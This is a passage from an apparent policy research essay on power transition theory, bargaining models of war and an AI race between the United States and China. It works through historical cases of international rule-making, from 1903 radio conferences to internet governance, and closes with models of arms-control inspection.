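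Organski thought dissatisfaction was essential to the theory, but researchers often leave it out of their tests because they cannot agree on how to measure it. If they counted a state as dissatisfied because it later went to war, the theory would be almost impossible to disprove. The lack of an agreed measure matters for China because scholars disagree about how much of the international order its government wants to change.

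Kim and Morrow, in *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?* (1992), doubted that war is especially likely when a rising state overtakes its rival. They argued that if both governments can see a shift coming, the rising state will demand concessions as it grows and the declining state will grant them, so grievances should not build up until they cause a major war. A predictable shift should affect those demands in the same way whether the rising state reaches 70, 100 or 130 percent of the other's strength. In their mathematical model, a rising state was generally readier to fight if it was less satisfied, was more willing to take risks, or expected the war to do less damage.

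Kim and Morrow assumed that no government starts a war it expects to be long and bloody, so they explained world wars as small wars that grew. World War I began with Austria-Hungary's declaration of war on Serbia, and World War II with a war between Germany and Poland. Other powers then joined because they had allies or interests at stake. A shift in power may therefore cause a small war that grows, even if nobody would have chosen the large one. Kim and Morrow also counted allies as part of a country's strength. A declining state can recruit allies to make up for its slower growth, so the actual shift in power may come after a rival's economy has passed its own.

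Lebow rejects this whole approach in *The Past and Future of War*. He collected data on wars since 1648 and found no support for power transition theory. Rising and dominant powers seldom fought mainly for security or material gain. They fought far more often over standing, meaning their rank and the respect other states showed them. A list of wars is good evidence of why states fought, but it can't be used to count the shifts in power that passed without war. His finding may also be easier to reconcile with Organski than he allows, because a country that wants the place its new strength has earned partly wants standing.

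### Allison's sixteen cases

In *Destined for War* (2017), the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison popularized the idea that war is likely when a rising power threatens to displace a ruling one. He called this "Thucydides's Trap", after the Greek historian who wrote that Sparta's fear of a rising Athens made war between them inevitable. Allison and his researchers found 16 such cases over five centuries, 12 of which ended in war. The four peaceful cases were Spain's rise past Portugal in the late 1400s, the United States' rise past Britain around 1900, the Cold War, and Germany's growing influence in Europe since 1990. Allison did not think war between the United States and China was certain, and he hoped leaders would learn from the four exceptions.

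The 75 percent rate of war in Allison's cases (12 of 16) is not a reliable estimate of the chance of a war with China. Allison's team chose the cases by judgment, and another team might well produce a different list. Historians can easily overlook rivalries that didn't lead to great wars, which would push the percentage up. The list also counts World War II twice, once for Germany and once for Japan.

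The cases also involve different kinds of shifts in power. Japan in 1941 had a much smaller economy than the United States and was not close to overtaking it. Germany after 1990 was gaining influence over Britain and France, which were its allies. Removing the Japanese case and keeping the German one would raise the share of peaceful outcomes, and doing the reverse would lower it. Several rivalries on the list ended very badly, but the list can't be used to calculate a reliable rate of war.

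*Roundtable XII-2* (DiCicco, Chong and colleagues, 2020) discusses a book by the political scientist Steve Chan that criticizes both Allison and power transition theory. Chan argues that Allison reduced Thucydides' history to a single cause and neglected leaders' choices. He also lists many great-power wars that happened without a power transition. Jack Levy agreed that a transition is neither necessary nor sufficient for war, but added that this does not settle how much transitions matter. Smoking, for example, is neither necessary nor sufficient for lung cancer but still makes it much more likely.

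Chan also worries that talk of dangerous transitions may help bring them about. A government that expects a rising rival to attack may treat the rival's ordinary growth as a threat, which gives the rival good reason to feel threatened. Something similar could happen in AI. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and a Chinese official who believed that would have to assume the worst about an American lead.

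### Which state starts the war

Organski first thought that the rising state would attack before it caught up. This is odd because the rising state would probably lose and could expect better odds by waiting, and Organski himself called such an attack foolish. After studying more cases, he and Kugler concluded that the rising state attacked after overtaking its rival. By 2000, other researchers in the same school were reporting that the risk of war was greatest before the rising state overtook its rival. Levy considers the question unresolved.

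The declining state has a clearer reason to fight early, because it is still ahead and its position worsens with each year it waits. Political scientists call this a preventive motive. Some power transition theorists reply that a leading state would hold back because attacking would break its own rules and might lose it allies. Levy doubts that a government afraid of losing its position would give these concerns much weight.

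In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland argued that strong states start major wars when they expect a deep decline that they cannot otherwise stop. Germany in 1914 is one of his main examples. It had a formidable army, but its leaders feared that Russia, with far more people and fast-growing industry, would be too strong for them within a few years. In power transition theory, Germany is instead a rising challenger, because its economy was overtaking Britain's. The war can therefore count as evidence for either theory, depending on whether one compares Germany with Russia or with Britain.

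In *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023), Michael Beckley looked at great powers over the past century and a half that had grown fast for years and then slowed sharply. They tended to become more repressive at home and more aggressive abroad, as their leaders tried to secure markets and resources while they still could. Beckley applies this to China, whose economic growth has slowed. If he is right, a Chinese government confident of catching up in AI may be less dangerous than one that thinks its chance is slipping away, and tighter chip controls could undermine that confidence.

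Two other studies address why many declining states did not attack. *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?* examines twelve shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945 and attributes the outcome to the declining state's military strategy. War was likely if its generals planned to win through rapid movement, and unlikely if they expected to wear the enemy down in a long fight. This fits Kim and Morrow's point about wars with few losses. AI could make war more likely if it led generals to believe that a sudden cyberattack or a swarm of drones would win quickly.

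*Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) claims that leaders of declining authoritarian states have usually preferred preventive war but that no democracy has ever started one. This offers limited reassurance about the United States, the declining state in most accounts of China's rise, because few democracies have ever been in that position. The United States also invaded Iraq in 2003 largely to stop it from becoming more dangerous later, although Iraq was not a rising great power.

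### Why a bargain can fail

Because war destroys lives and wealth, two sides could in principle both do better by dividing what they are fighting over according to their chances of winning. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why rational leaders would fail to do this. One of his answers was the commitment problem, in which a state that is growing stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. Robert Powell built on this in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), tracing many breakdowns in bargaining to large, rapid shifts in power.

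A small example shows how this works. Two states divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The declining state would win a war today with a chance of 0.8, at a one-time cost of 0.1, and the winner would keep the whole prize in both periods. The future matters a little less than the present, so both states multiply the second period by 0.9. A war today is then worth this much to the declining state:

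0.8 × (1 + 0.9) − 0.1 = 1.42

Suppose that it keeps the peace instead and its chance of winning falls by 0.4, to 0.4. A war in the second period would be worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. The rising state makes the offer in that period, and it will offer exactly 0.3, because the declining state would do no better by fighting. The most that the rising state can do to prevent a war today is to give up the whole of the first prize. The best possible peace is therefore worth:

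1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 1.27

The declining state attacks because it expects 1.42 from war and only 1.27 from peace, although both states could do better. It would keep the peace if it could count on about 0.47 in the second period. The rising state would willingly promise that much, since it would still do better than in a war it would probably lose. But both governments know from the start that the rising state can get away with offering 0.3 when the second period arrives.

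If the chance of winning falls by only 0.2, to 0.6, a later war is worth 0.5 and the best peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1.45. That is slightly better than war, so a bargain is possible. With these numbers the limit is a fall of about 0.23. More generally, let *p* be the declining state's chance of winning today, *d* the fall in that chance, *c* its cost of war and *w* the weight on the future. As long as the declining state could still gain something by fighting later, peace is possible when:

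*d* ≤ (1 − *p* + *c*(1 − *w*)) / *w*

The main term is 1 − *p*. A state that would almost certainly win today already expects nearly the whole prize, so the rising state can offer it little more to wait. Similarly, a slow shift in power is safer than a fast one because, when the same change is spread over many periods, the rising state can make up for each small step with a concession before the next.

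In the example above, the shift happens whatever the two states do. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asked why the rising state would not agree to grow less. States have accepted demilitarized zones and given up weapons programs for this sort of reason. In his model, where each side knows everything relevant about the other, shifts in power never lead to war if the states can negotiate over the sources of their power. The rising state in the example is better off with a peaceful shift of 0.2 than with a war today, so it should accept a limit of 0.2 if the other state can check that it complies.

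### The size and speed of an AI shift

Pacing and limits on computing power are attempts at the sort of bargain Chadefaux describes. They require each government to see what the other is doing, which is hard with AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that governments cannot count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments could therefore disagree about which of them is ahead, and each might enter a war expecting to win. But the paper also suggests that advanced AI might help monitor agreements and perhaps let states make binding commitments, which would directly weaken the commitment problem.

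Power transition theorists can fit AI into their framework fairly easily. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, treats AI as a change in the sources of national power rather than as one more weapon. If AI makes workers more productive and governments more effective, the usual measures of national power should eventually reflect this. Power would shift slowly this way, because companies and armies have to buy the technology and reorganize around it. Powell's argument implies that a slow shift leaves time to bargain.

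Rendall and colleagues worry about the faster route, in which AI systems might do so much of the work of improving AI that progress speeds up sharply. Researchers call this an intelligence explosion. It could produce superintelligence in the older sense of the word, AI far more capable than people. Some analysts think the first country to have it could gain a decisive advantage over every other. No past power transition resembles this, because industrial countries took decades to overtake each other and other governments could see the factories being built.

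Uncertainty matters as much as speed. Suppose the declining state in the example thinks its rival's AI will either leave it with no chance of winning any later war or change nothing. If the loss from war is still 0.1, attacking becomes worthwhile once the state puts the probability of the first outcome above one in three. A government that thinks superintelligence is science fiction will stay below that threshold, but a single alarming intelligence report, correct or not, could quickly raise its estimate above it.

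An intelligence explosion would also change which country has the preventive motive. In most accounts of China's rise, the United States fears decline. But if the leader's AI starts to pull away, the country behind is the one about to lose its position. The larger lead that Anthropic wants might reduce the pressure on American companies, but it might also give the Chinese government more reason to act before the lead becomes permanent.

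### Nuclear weapons and preventive attack

A nuclear war would do far more damage than the 0.1 assumed in the example. If the damage rises to 0.6, a war today is worth 0.92 to the declining state. The rising state can offer it a prize of 1 today, so the declining state should prefer peace even if it expects to get nothing afterward. Organski and Kugler doubted that nuclear weapons had made this much difference to great-power rivalry. Most of the evidence since 1945 seems to be against them, though it comes mainly from one long rivalry, between the United States and the Soviet Union. The example also values the worst peace at zero, but a government that expected conquest or destruction would value it much lower.

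Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) built a policy on the preventive motive in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt had chaired the US national commission on AI, and Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expected that if one state made a bid for AI dominance, a rival that saw it would sabotage the project, first through spying and covert interference and, if necessary, through cyberattacks or strikes on data centers. They called the resulting standoff "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They thought the threat could keep the peace, because no state would gain from a bid its rivals would wreck.

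For that threat to deter anyone, each government has to know what would provoke an attack and believe that the attack would work. Both conditions are doubtful. AI projects improve gradually, with no event as visible as a nuclear test to separate ordinary research from a bid for dominance. If one government decides that a project has become a bid for dominance sooner than its rival expects, it may attack while the rival still thinks it is safe. And if sabotage only delays the project, the attacker will have angered a nuclear power that can still go on to build what the attacker feared.

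Rendall and colleagues take the danger of attack seriously but give several reasons why one may not happen. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence until it exists. Cyberattacks might not stop a rival's program. Both of the leading countries have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either one starting a war over research that looks harmless. But they also cite the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the American government risked nuclear war rather than accept Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were evidently going through an intelligence explosion. They say China does not yet seem set on a race, and they recommend that the United States avoid provoking one. They also fear that racing would lead people to lose control of AI altogether, a danger that formal models of racing address more directly.

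Much depends on whether AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. Deterrence works because a country hit by a first strike can still strike back from submarines and mobile launchers that the attacker could not find. Some analysts worry that AI could find them, or could run a missile defense that stops every missile. Fearon, who set out the commitment problem, doubts this. Rendall and colleagues report his view that countermeasures could defeat such methods even if a superintelligence designed them. For example, submarines can change course and launcher crews can set out decoys. But a government that fears its missiles will soon be useless may still be quicker to fire them in a crisis, or may hand the decision to a machine that can respond faster.

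### The case for a peaceful transition

He, Wivel and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding change in times of crises*, are more hopeful. They expect the United States to decline relative to China and think this can happen peacefully. Nuclear weapons deter both countries from direct war, and they argue that current military technology favors defense, whereas European leaders before 1914 believed in quick offensives and short wars. States can also compete in other ways, such as through economic pressure and coalitions inside international institutions. They point out that the most recent great shift in power, the end of the Cold War, was relatively peaceful.

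The Soviet collapse supports their case less than it might seem to, because the Soviet Union was the challenger and its collapse left the leading state with nothing to prevent. It does show that a declining nuclear power can accept an enormous loss of position without starting a major war, which is evidence against the simplest version of Copeland's theory. But it is only one case, and it depended a good deal on who was governing in Moscow.

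He and colleagues also expect AI to spread power beyond governments, to companies, nongovernmental organizations and wealthy individuals. If many groups have advanced AI, a single state is less likely to gain the decisive advantage that would tempt others to attack it. They concede that their argument for peace would be much weaker if one great power or coalition had sole control of an offensive weapon that nobody could stop. They think this is unlikely in the near term because advanced technology spreads quickly.

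The spread of power to companies may make a sudden monopoly less likely, but it may also make an agreement between governments harder to keep. A government can limit its own missiles, but private companies that compete with each other own the most capable American AI. An American president who promised China to slow down would have to make those companies comply, and Chinese officials would have to believe that he could.

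The two papers disagree mainly about how quickly a breakthrough would spread. Rendall and colleagues fear that an intelligence explosion could leave rivals no time to copy a breakthrough, though they acknowledge the view that espionage would make any advantage short-lived. Past experience favors He and colleagues, since rivals have copied most important technologies, and Chinese AI developers have followed American ones by months rather than decades. But if AI came to do most of the work of improving itself, a lead of a few months might matter much more than it does now, so the history of earlier industrial and military technologies can't settle the question.

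War could also start in a more ordinary way, over Taiwan. Taiwan's factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips, and China claims the island as its territory. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis there more likely to end in war. He and colleagues do not rule out a large war over Taiwan, though they consider a major one between the United States and China unlikely. A small war there could grow in the way Kim and Morrow describe, since the United States arms Taiwan and has treaty allies nearby in Japan and the Philippines. A blockade that began over the island's status could cut off the chips that American AI companies depend on, and the American government would then have to decide whether to intervene when its lead in AI was also at stake.

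## Who wrote the rules for earlier technologies: radio, warships, nuclear arms and the internet

Research on rising powers focuses on war, so it barely tests the claim that staying ahead in a technology helps a country set the rules. Earlier technologies offer a more direct test. Scholars of international rule-making have several explanations for who gets their way, and none treats a technological lead as the main cause.

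### What scholars expect

The political scientist Stephen Krasner studied radio, telephones and satellites in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). He thought the usual problem was that several agreements would work, and countries fought over which one to choose. For example, two neighbors both gain from any shared plan that stops their radio stations from interfering with each other, but each prefers the plan that gives it more of the good frequencies. Economists use the term Pareto frontier for the set of agreements that cannot be improved for one side without making the other worse off. Krasner argued that power decides which agreement on that frontier countries reach. Many of his colleagues focused instead on the useful agreements that they thought countries missed because they lacked information or trust.

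He also found that countries sometimes made no rules, when power was very uneven and they disagreed about basic principles. For example, a country that can photograph others from orbit without their permission has little reason to negotiate for it. On this view, a large enough lead can make the leading country less interested in rules.

In *All Politics Is Global* (2007), Daniel Drezner measured power mainly by the size of a country's home market. He argued that global regulation works only when the great powers agree on it. For the economic rules he studied, those powers were the United States and the European Union. They can usually bring other countries along when they agree. Otherwise, each recruits allies for its own standard, and the world ends up with two.

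Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli put more weight on organization in *The New Global Rulers* (2011). They surveyed companies about the private bodies that write international standards for products and accounting. In the bodies that set product standards, European companies often got more of what they wanted than American ones, even in industries where the Americans were just as advanced. Each European country had one national standards organization that learned of proposals early and argued for a single position. The United States had hundreds of competing standards organizations, and its companies often got involved late or without a shared position. Organization would also explain how China gained a say over AI standards in 2018 while it was behind in the technology.

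Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2020) explains how the European Union regulates companies far outside its borders. A company that wants European customers has to follow European rules, and may find it cheaper to follow them everywhere than to make two versions of its product. Bradford thinks this requires a large market, officials able to enforce strict rules and the political will to write them. The rules also have to target something that can't easily move elsewhere, such as consumers, and the product has to be costly to make in separate versions. European privacy law spread this way, although most of the largest internet companies were American.

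Fang and Zhang (2025), in *Reconceptualizing Technological Leadership*, distinguish being ahead from leading. Usain Bolt, they point out, was the world's fastest sprinter, but his competitors did not regard him as their leader, whereas Sebastian Coe, a former champion runner, went on to run the sport's governing body. A country can also buy or copy another's technology without becoming its follower. Japanese carmakers studied American factories closely and then overtook them. By this definition a country leads only if others accept its rules, so the definition can't explain why they accept them. It does show a weak step in the argument that exports bring influence, since a customer may want only the product.

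### Radio, 1903–1912

At the start of the twentieth century, the Marconi Company, based in Britain, had the largest network of radio stations on ships and coasts. It refused to exchange messages with stations that used other makers' equipment. A shipowner who wanted to reach the network therefore needed Marconi equipment, and each new customer made the network more useful to the next. According to Balbi's *How Marconi Influenced Italian Telegraphic Policy*, the German, French and American governments saw this as a British attempt to extend to radio the control Britain already had over undersea telegraph cables.

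In 1902 Prince Henry, the German emperor's brother, sailed home from the United States on a ship with German radio equipment. Operators at a Marconi station near the Isle of Wight began exchanging messages with the ship but stopped when they discovered the rival equipment. *The International Preliminary Conference to Formulate Regulations Governing Wireless Telegraphy* (Waterbury, 1903), written by one of the American delegates, recounts how the emperor then called an international conference.

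Nine governments met in Berlin in August 1903, and the main question was whether radio stations should have to accept messages from any make of equipment. The German chairman argued that a monopoly would hold back a young technology. Luigi Solari, an Italian delegate who also managed Marconi's business in Italy, replied that the world should for the time being choose the one system with the longest range and the best organization. Only Marconi's system met those criteria, though Solari said he had no fixed preference.

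Marconi had let the Italian armed forces use his patents for free, and in return the Italian government had promised to use only Marconi equipment for commercial messages for 14 years. Balbi calls this a kind of blackmail. Britain and Italy refused to accept the conference's conclusions.

At a second Berlin conference in 1906, the British government accepted the principle that radio stations should communicate with each other whatever equipment they used, in exchange for the right to exempt some stations. This left Italy isolated. The resulting convention listed 27 countries (Howeth, 1963, *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy*). Its annex grew into the Radio Regulations that governments still use, according to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Britain, Italy and Japan did not accept the principle for messages between ships until June 1912, two months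 after the *Titanic* sank. Press Association's *Wireless Telegraphy* reported their change of mind alongside evidence from the *Titanic* inquiries that ships with Marconi equipment communicated only with each other.

A rising power proposed the rule and eventually got it adopted despite opposition from the country with the dominant company. Marconi's customer base gave Britain bargaining power, but the way he used it united most of the other governments against him. Those governments could also hurt him, because each controlled its own coast. In Krasner's terms, nobody could settle the matter alone, so everyone had a reason to make rules.

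Marconi's technical lead was also smaller than his commercial one. Waterbury reports that the company refused to take part in American and Austrian trials against its competitors, and that the US Navy found a German system the best of those it tested. Waterbury had voted with the majority against Marconi, so he was not a neutral witness. But the British government was not fully committed to the company, since its army and post office were already trying out German equipment.

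### Warships, 1912 and 1922

Before World War I, Britain had the world's largest navy and Germany was building one to challenge it. In February 1912 the British war minister, Lord Haldane, went to Berlin to discuss slowing the buildup. Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality if Germany found itself at war in Europe. Britain would only promise not to join an unprovoked attack on Germany, because neutrality might have left France to face Germany alone. The talks failed, and Germany went ahead with a new law to expand its fleet.

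Winston Churchill, who ran the British navy, then proposed a "naval holiday," a year in which neither country would build new battleships. Like joint pacing, this would have kept the leader ahead, and German leaders refused. Britain kept building faster than Germany, which soon began putting more of its money into its army, so Britain won the race without an agreed rule.

After the First World War, the rising naval power was the United States. Britain still had a large fleet, but it was deeply in debt to the American government, and the United States had the money and steel to outbuild it. In November 1921, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes opened a conference in Washington by proposing that the United States, Britain and Japan scrap 66 large warships, built or under construction, and start no new ones for ten years. Thirty of the 66 were American. Hughes named the individual ships,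 which few delegates had expected, and his list became the starting point for the talks.

The treaty of February 1922 gave Britain and the United States equal tonnage in battleships and similar large warships, and Japan 60 percent as much. France and Italy accepted smaller shares. Britain gave up its supremacy because it would probably have lost a race to keep it. Japan had wanted 70 percent, but American codebreakers had read its government's telegrams and knew it would settle for less.

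Japan also got something in return. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, notes that the United States agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific, which gave Japan a substantial advantage in its own region. Each side could therefore believe it had gained where it cared most. The limits on large ships held for over a decade, although governments built more cruisers, which the treaty did not limit in number. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

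Hughes's influence came more from the fleet Americans could build if the talks failed than from the one they already had. He also had to offer to scrap more ships than anyone else, including several partly built ones. The AI equivalent of that shipbuilding capacity would be the capacity to make chips and power data centers in the coming years, which a comparison of today's best models does not measure.

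### The Baruch Plan, 1946

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949. If a large lead lets a country write the rules, the United States should have had an exceptionally good chance to write them for nuclear arms in those years.

The American government wrote the first draft of the rules for nuclear arms. In March 1946, a group of officials and scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors. They thought inspectors alone could not reliably catch cheating in facilities that governments owned. That June, Bernard Baruch, a financier and President Harry Truman's chosen negotiator, presented a revised version to the United Nations. He added that no country should be able to veto the punishment of a cheater. Under the plan, the United States would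 stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which countries would ban and destroy their atomic weapons first and settle the details of control afterward. The American government would not give up its bombs in return for a promise, and the Soviet government would not open its territory to a body it expected the United States to dominate. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan never took effect. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

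The American nuclear lead let Baruch write the draft and win nearly all the votes, but he could not get the consent of the Soviet Union, the country that mattered most. From the Soviet point of view, the plan would have stopped the Soviet program while the United States still had bombs. If the plan had broken down halfway, the Americans would have kept their knowledge and perhaps their weapons, and would have learned a good deal about Soviet industry. The United States also faced a commitment problem, because it could not be sure what the Soviet Union would do once the American bombs were gone.

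This casts some doubt on Anthropic's expectation that talks with China would go best while the United States held a large advantage. Historians disagree about whether Stalin would have accepted any plan. He had ordered an all-out effort to build a bomb in August 1945, and Soviet spies had already obtained much of the American design. If he would have refused any plan, we can learn little from the case about leads in general. But it does show that even a monopoly is not enough to secure an agreement when the other side thinks it can catch up.

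### The Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968

The two superpowers later persuaded most other countries to forgo nuclear weapons, though neither would give up its own. By the mid-1960s Britain, France and China also had nuclear weapons, and the American and Soviet governments worried about who would be next. The Soviet government was especially worried about West Germany.

Ireland had raised the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations several years earlier. The superpowers made little progress while the United States was considering a shared NATO nuclear fleet that would have included West German crews. Once it dropped the idea, the two countries could agree on a text, and in August 1967 they submitted identical drafts to a disarmament committee they co-chaired in Geneva.

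The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which the superpowers opened for signature in July 1968, allowed countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 to keep their weapons. Every other member promised not to acquire any and accepted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, these countries got a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith toward disarmament. They had pressed for stronger versions of both, and for regular conferences to review how the treaty was working. The superpowers made these concessions because the treaty would have been nearly worthless without countries such as West Germany, Japan and Sweden.

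Nearly every country eventually joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Pakistan and Israel did not, and all three built nuclear weapons. North Korea joined, announced in 2003 that it was leaving, and later tested a bomb.

This case supports Drezner's view that great powers can usually get a rule adopted if they agree. It also supports the optimistic side of the near-peer argument, since having a rival close to the leader helped make the agreement possible. But the rule mainly limited countries that were behind both of them. An American-Chinese agreement to keep the most dangerous AI away from everyone else might be easier to reach than one that limited the two themselves. It would also put China's government in the kind of exclusive group it says it opposes.

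### Missiles with several warheads, 1968–1975

In August 1968 the United States began flight tests of missiles that could carry several nuclear warheads and send each to a different target. The Soviet Union had nothing comparable. The two governments began talks on limiting strategic weapons in 1969, so the Americans could have offered to give up this technology before either side had deployed it.

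Each side made an offer that the other was almost certain to refuse. The American negotiators proposed a ban on testing and deployment, with inspectors on Soviet territory, which Soviet leaders had always rejected. The Soviet negotiators proposed a ban on production and deployment that allowed testing. Testing would have let them catch up in knowledge, and the United States could not have checked what Soviet factories were making. In April 1970 the US Senate urged both countries to suspend new deployments, but the American military put the first of the new missiles into service that June.

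The agreements of May 1972 did not limit multiple warheads on missiles. One agreement froze the number of missile launchers and allowed the Soviet Union more than the United States. American officials accepted this partly because their missiles would carry more warheads. The Soviet Union tested its own multiple warheads in 1973 and began deploying them about two years later. Its larger missiles could carry more warheads than American ones. By the late 1970s, American officials feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy most of their land-based missiles. Henry Kissinger, who had been President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world in which both sides had these weapons.

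The lead had lasted about five years. But a ban might have failed anyway, because the Soviet government might have hidden its tests among ordinary missile launches, and it never made an offer that would have stopped its own research.

The same negotiations covered missile defenses, where Nixon's defense officials thought American electronics gave them another advantage. Maurer describes how their demands changed with what Congress seemed willing to fund. In 1970, the officials expected money for only two sites, so the American side proposed low limits, and the Soviet side agreed in principle. The next year, the officials hoped for four sites and asked for four American sites for each Soviet one. The American delegates lowered this to two for one, but the Soviets insisted on equality. Nixon and Kissinger concluded that only equality was negotiable, and the 1972 treaty allowed each country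 two sites. Better technology did not get the Americans better terms, but the treaty did let them continue their research and included a clause that let them withdraw.

### The internet, 1998–2016

The American government paid for the research network from which the internet grew, and its contractors kept the master list that computers use to find domains such as .com or .de. Whoever controls that list could, in principle, cut off a domain. In 1998 President Bill Clinton's administration arranged for a private nonprofit in California, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), to manage the list under contract. Companies, engineers, governments and other users would take part. The administration expected the government's role to end by 2000, but it lasted until 2016.

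Many governments objected to an arrangement that gave the United States a special position. At UN summits in 2003 and 2005, China, Brazil and others wanted governments to have more control, and the European Union proposed a compromise. The result was a yearly forum with no power to make decisions. In December 2012 governments met in Dubai to revise a telecommunications treaty, and Russia, China and several Arab states wanted it to cover parts of the internet. Eighty-nine countries signed the final text and 55 did not, among them the United States, Japan and most of Europe. Although more countries signed than refused, the United States kept the system it wanted because ICANN did not depend on the treaty.

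Pressure grew in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former American intelligence contractor, revealed how much of the world's internet traffic the United States was spying on. The next year the American government offered to give up its contract, provided that no government or group of governments took its place. The contract ended on October 1, 2016, over objections from some Republicans that Obama was giving the internet away. His administration gave up its formal power on terms that kept rival governments from acquiring it.

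Of the six cases, the internet best supports the claim that staying ahead helps a country set the rules. Americans built the system, ran it, and set up ICANN, which manages its names and numbers, before most other governments were paying attention. By 2008, when China had more internet users than the United States, anyone starting a competing naming system would have had to persuade everyone to switch. But ICANN doesn't control what people may read or what companies may do with their data. China built its own system of censorship while using ICANN's domain names, and Europe wrote the most influential privacy law.

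### How the routes from lead to influence worked

The table compares the cases with the five routes by which American and Chinese speakers expect a lead in AI to bring influence. A dash means the route played little part in that case.

| Case | Market adoption | Bargaining with access | Expertise | Precedent | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Helped Marconi, then united others against him | Won over Italy | Italy's appeal to the best system failed | Other countries rejected Marconi's practice | – |
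| Warships | – | – | – | Hughes's offer to scrap American ships set the terms | Britain's lead in 1912 brought no deal |
| Baruch Plan | – | Sharing atomic knowledge was not enough | American experts wrote the draft | – | Four years of monopoly brought no deal |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | – | Peaceful technology in return for no bombs | Helped both superpowers | – | – |
| Multiple warheads | – | – | – | The Soviet Union copied the deployment | The United States did not use its lead to pause |
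| Internet | Made a rival system costly | – | Engineers ran the system from the start | ICANN became the default | Americans organized before others did |

Market adoption helped the leader set the rules when it used that adoption to run a service others could join, but caused a backlash when Marconi used it to shut competitors out. Offering access to a technology won agreement from countries that wanted it and could not easily make it themselves, but not from the Soviet Union, which could. China is somewhere in between on chips today, since its companies want the best American chips but also make their own.

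Slack, the room a lead gives a country to slow down, mattered least. No leader slowed down on its own to work out safeguards, so we can't tell from these cases whether that would have worked. The Washington treaty depended instead on the American threat to outbuild every other navy. An American government could similarly threaten to outbuild China in data centers, but this would work only if China's government believed it would lose the race and be better off with a deal.

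### Why inspection is hard to accept

A state that accepts limits on its weapons wants to know that its rival is keeping to them. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the need for inspections is the main obstacle to arms control. Inspectors have to see enough to catch cheating, but what they see may also help their government win a war. For example, a visit that confirms a base holds no banned missiles may also reveal how to attack it.

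Their mathematical model has one state that may secretly arm and another that watches it. In each period, secret arming costs *k* and succeeds with probability *q*. If it has not yet succeeded, the watching state detects it with probability *t*. Let *v* be what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, *g* what the cheater gains if it succeeds rather than being caught, and *w* the weight on the next period. Without inspectors, a deal can last only if:

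*w* × [*q* + *t*(1 − *q*)] × *v* ≥ *w* × *q* × *g* − *k*

The left side is the most the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose that *w* is 0.9, *q* is 0.1, *v* is 1, *g* is 6 and *k* is 0.05. The right side is then 0.49. If spies and satellites would catch the cheater 20 percent of the time, the left side is about 0.25 and no deal can last. At 60 percent, the left side is about 0.58 and a deal is possible.

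Inspectors can raise *t*, but what they learn can also make an attack more attractive to the watching state. Suppose peace is worth 10 in total, and that without a deal the watching state would get 7 and the other state 2. If the other state succeeded in arming, its position would be worth 8. It could expect about 2.5 from expelling the inspectors and starting to arm, so the deal must give it at least that much, leaving at most about 7.5 for the watching state. If the inspectors learn enough to make an attack worth 8 to the watching state, it will prefer attacking to keeping the deal. The other state can foresee this, so it will not let the inspectors in.

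The Washington treaty needed no inspectors because a battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and the British navy was confident it would hear about any new one. Governments failed to limit armies and aircraft in the same period. Factories that made civilian planes could switch to bombers, so only close inspection would have convinced governments that their rivals were complying. Britain refused such inspections, partly because they would have revealed how few military supplies it had.

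Inspections in Iraq show that this can end in war. Iraq had stopped its banned weapons programs by 1996, but Saddam Hussein kept obstructing inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that he was protecting himself. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the inspectors wanted to enter his palaces and question the office that both hid weapons programs and ran his personal security. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

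Better technology can help inspectors check compliance with a treaty without exposing other secrets. In the early 1980s the American government demanded that inspectors be free to go anywhere at any time to check a ban on medium-range missiles, then realized that it did not want Soviet inspectors doing this in the United States. The two sides settled on narrower inspections in 1987. At one Soviet factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without learning the design of the permitted ones.

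A large AI data center, like a battleship, takes a long time to build, and it is hard to hide from satellites. But its chips, like aircraft, have both civilian and military uses. The same chips can serve a hospital, train a frontier model or plan a cyberattack. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe argue that agreements are hardest when military uses are difficult to tell from civilian ones and the technology is widely used in both the economy and the armed forces. Both seem true of AI. An inspector with enough access to see what a company is training might also be able to steal the model. A sensor that reported only how much computing a data center was doing would be safer, if both governments trusted it.

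### Whether arms agreements follow parity

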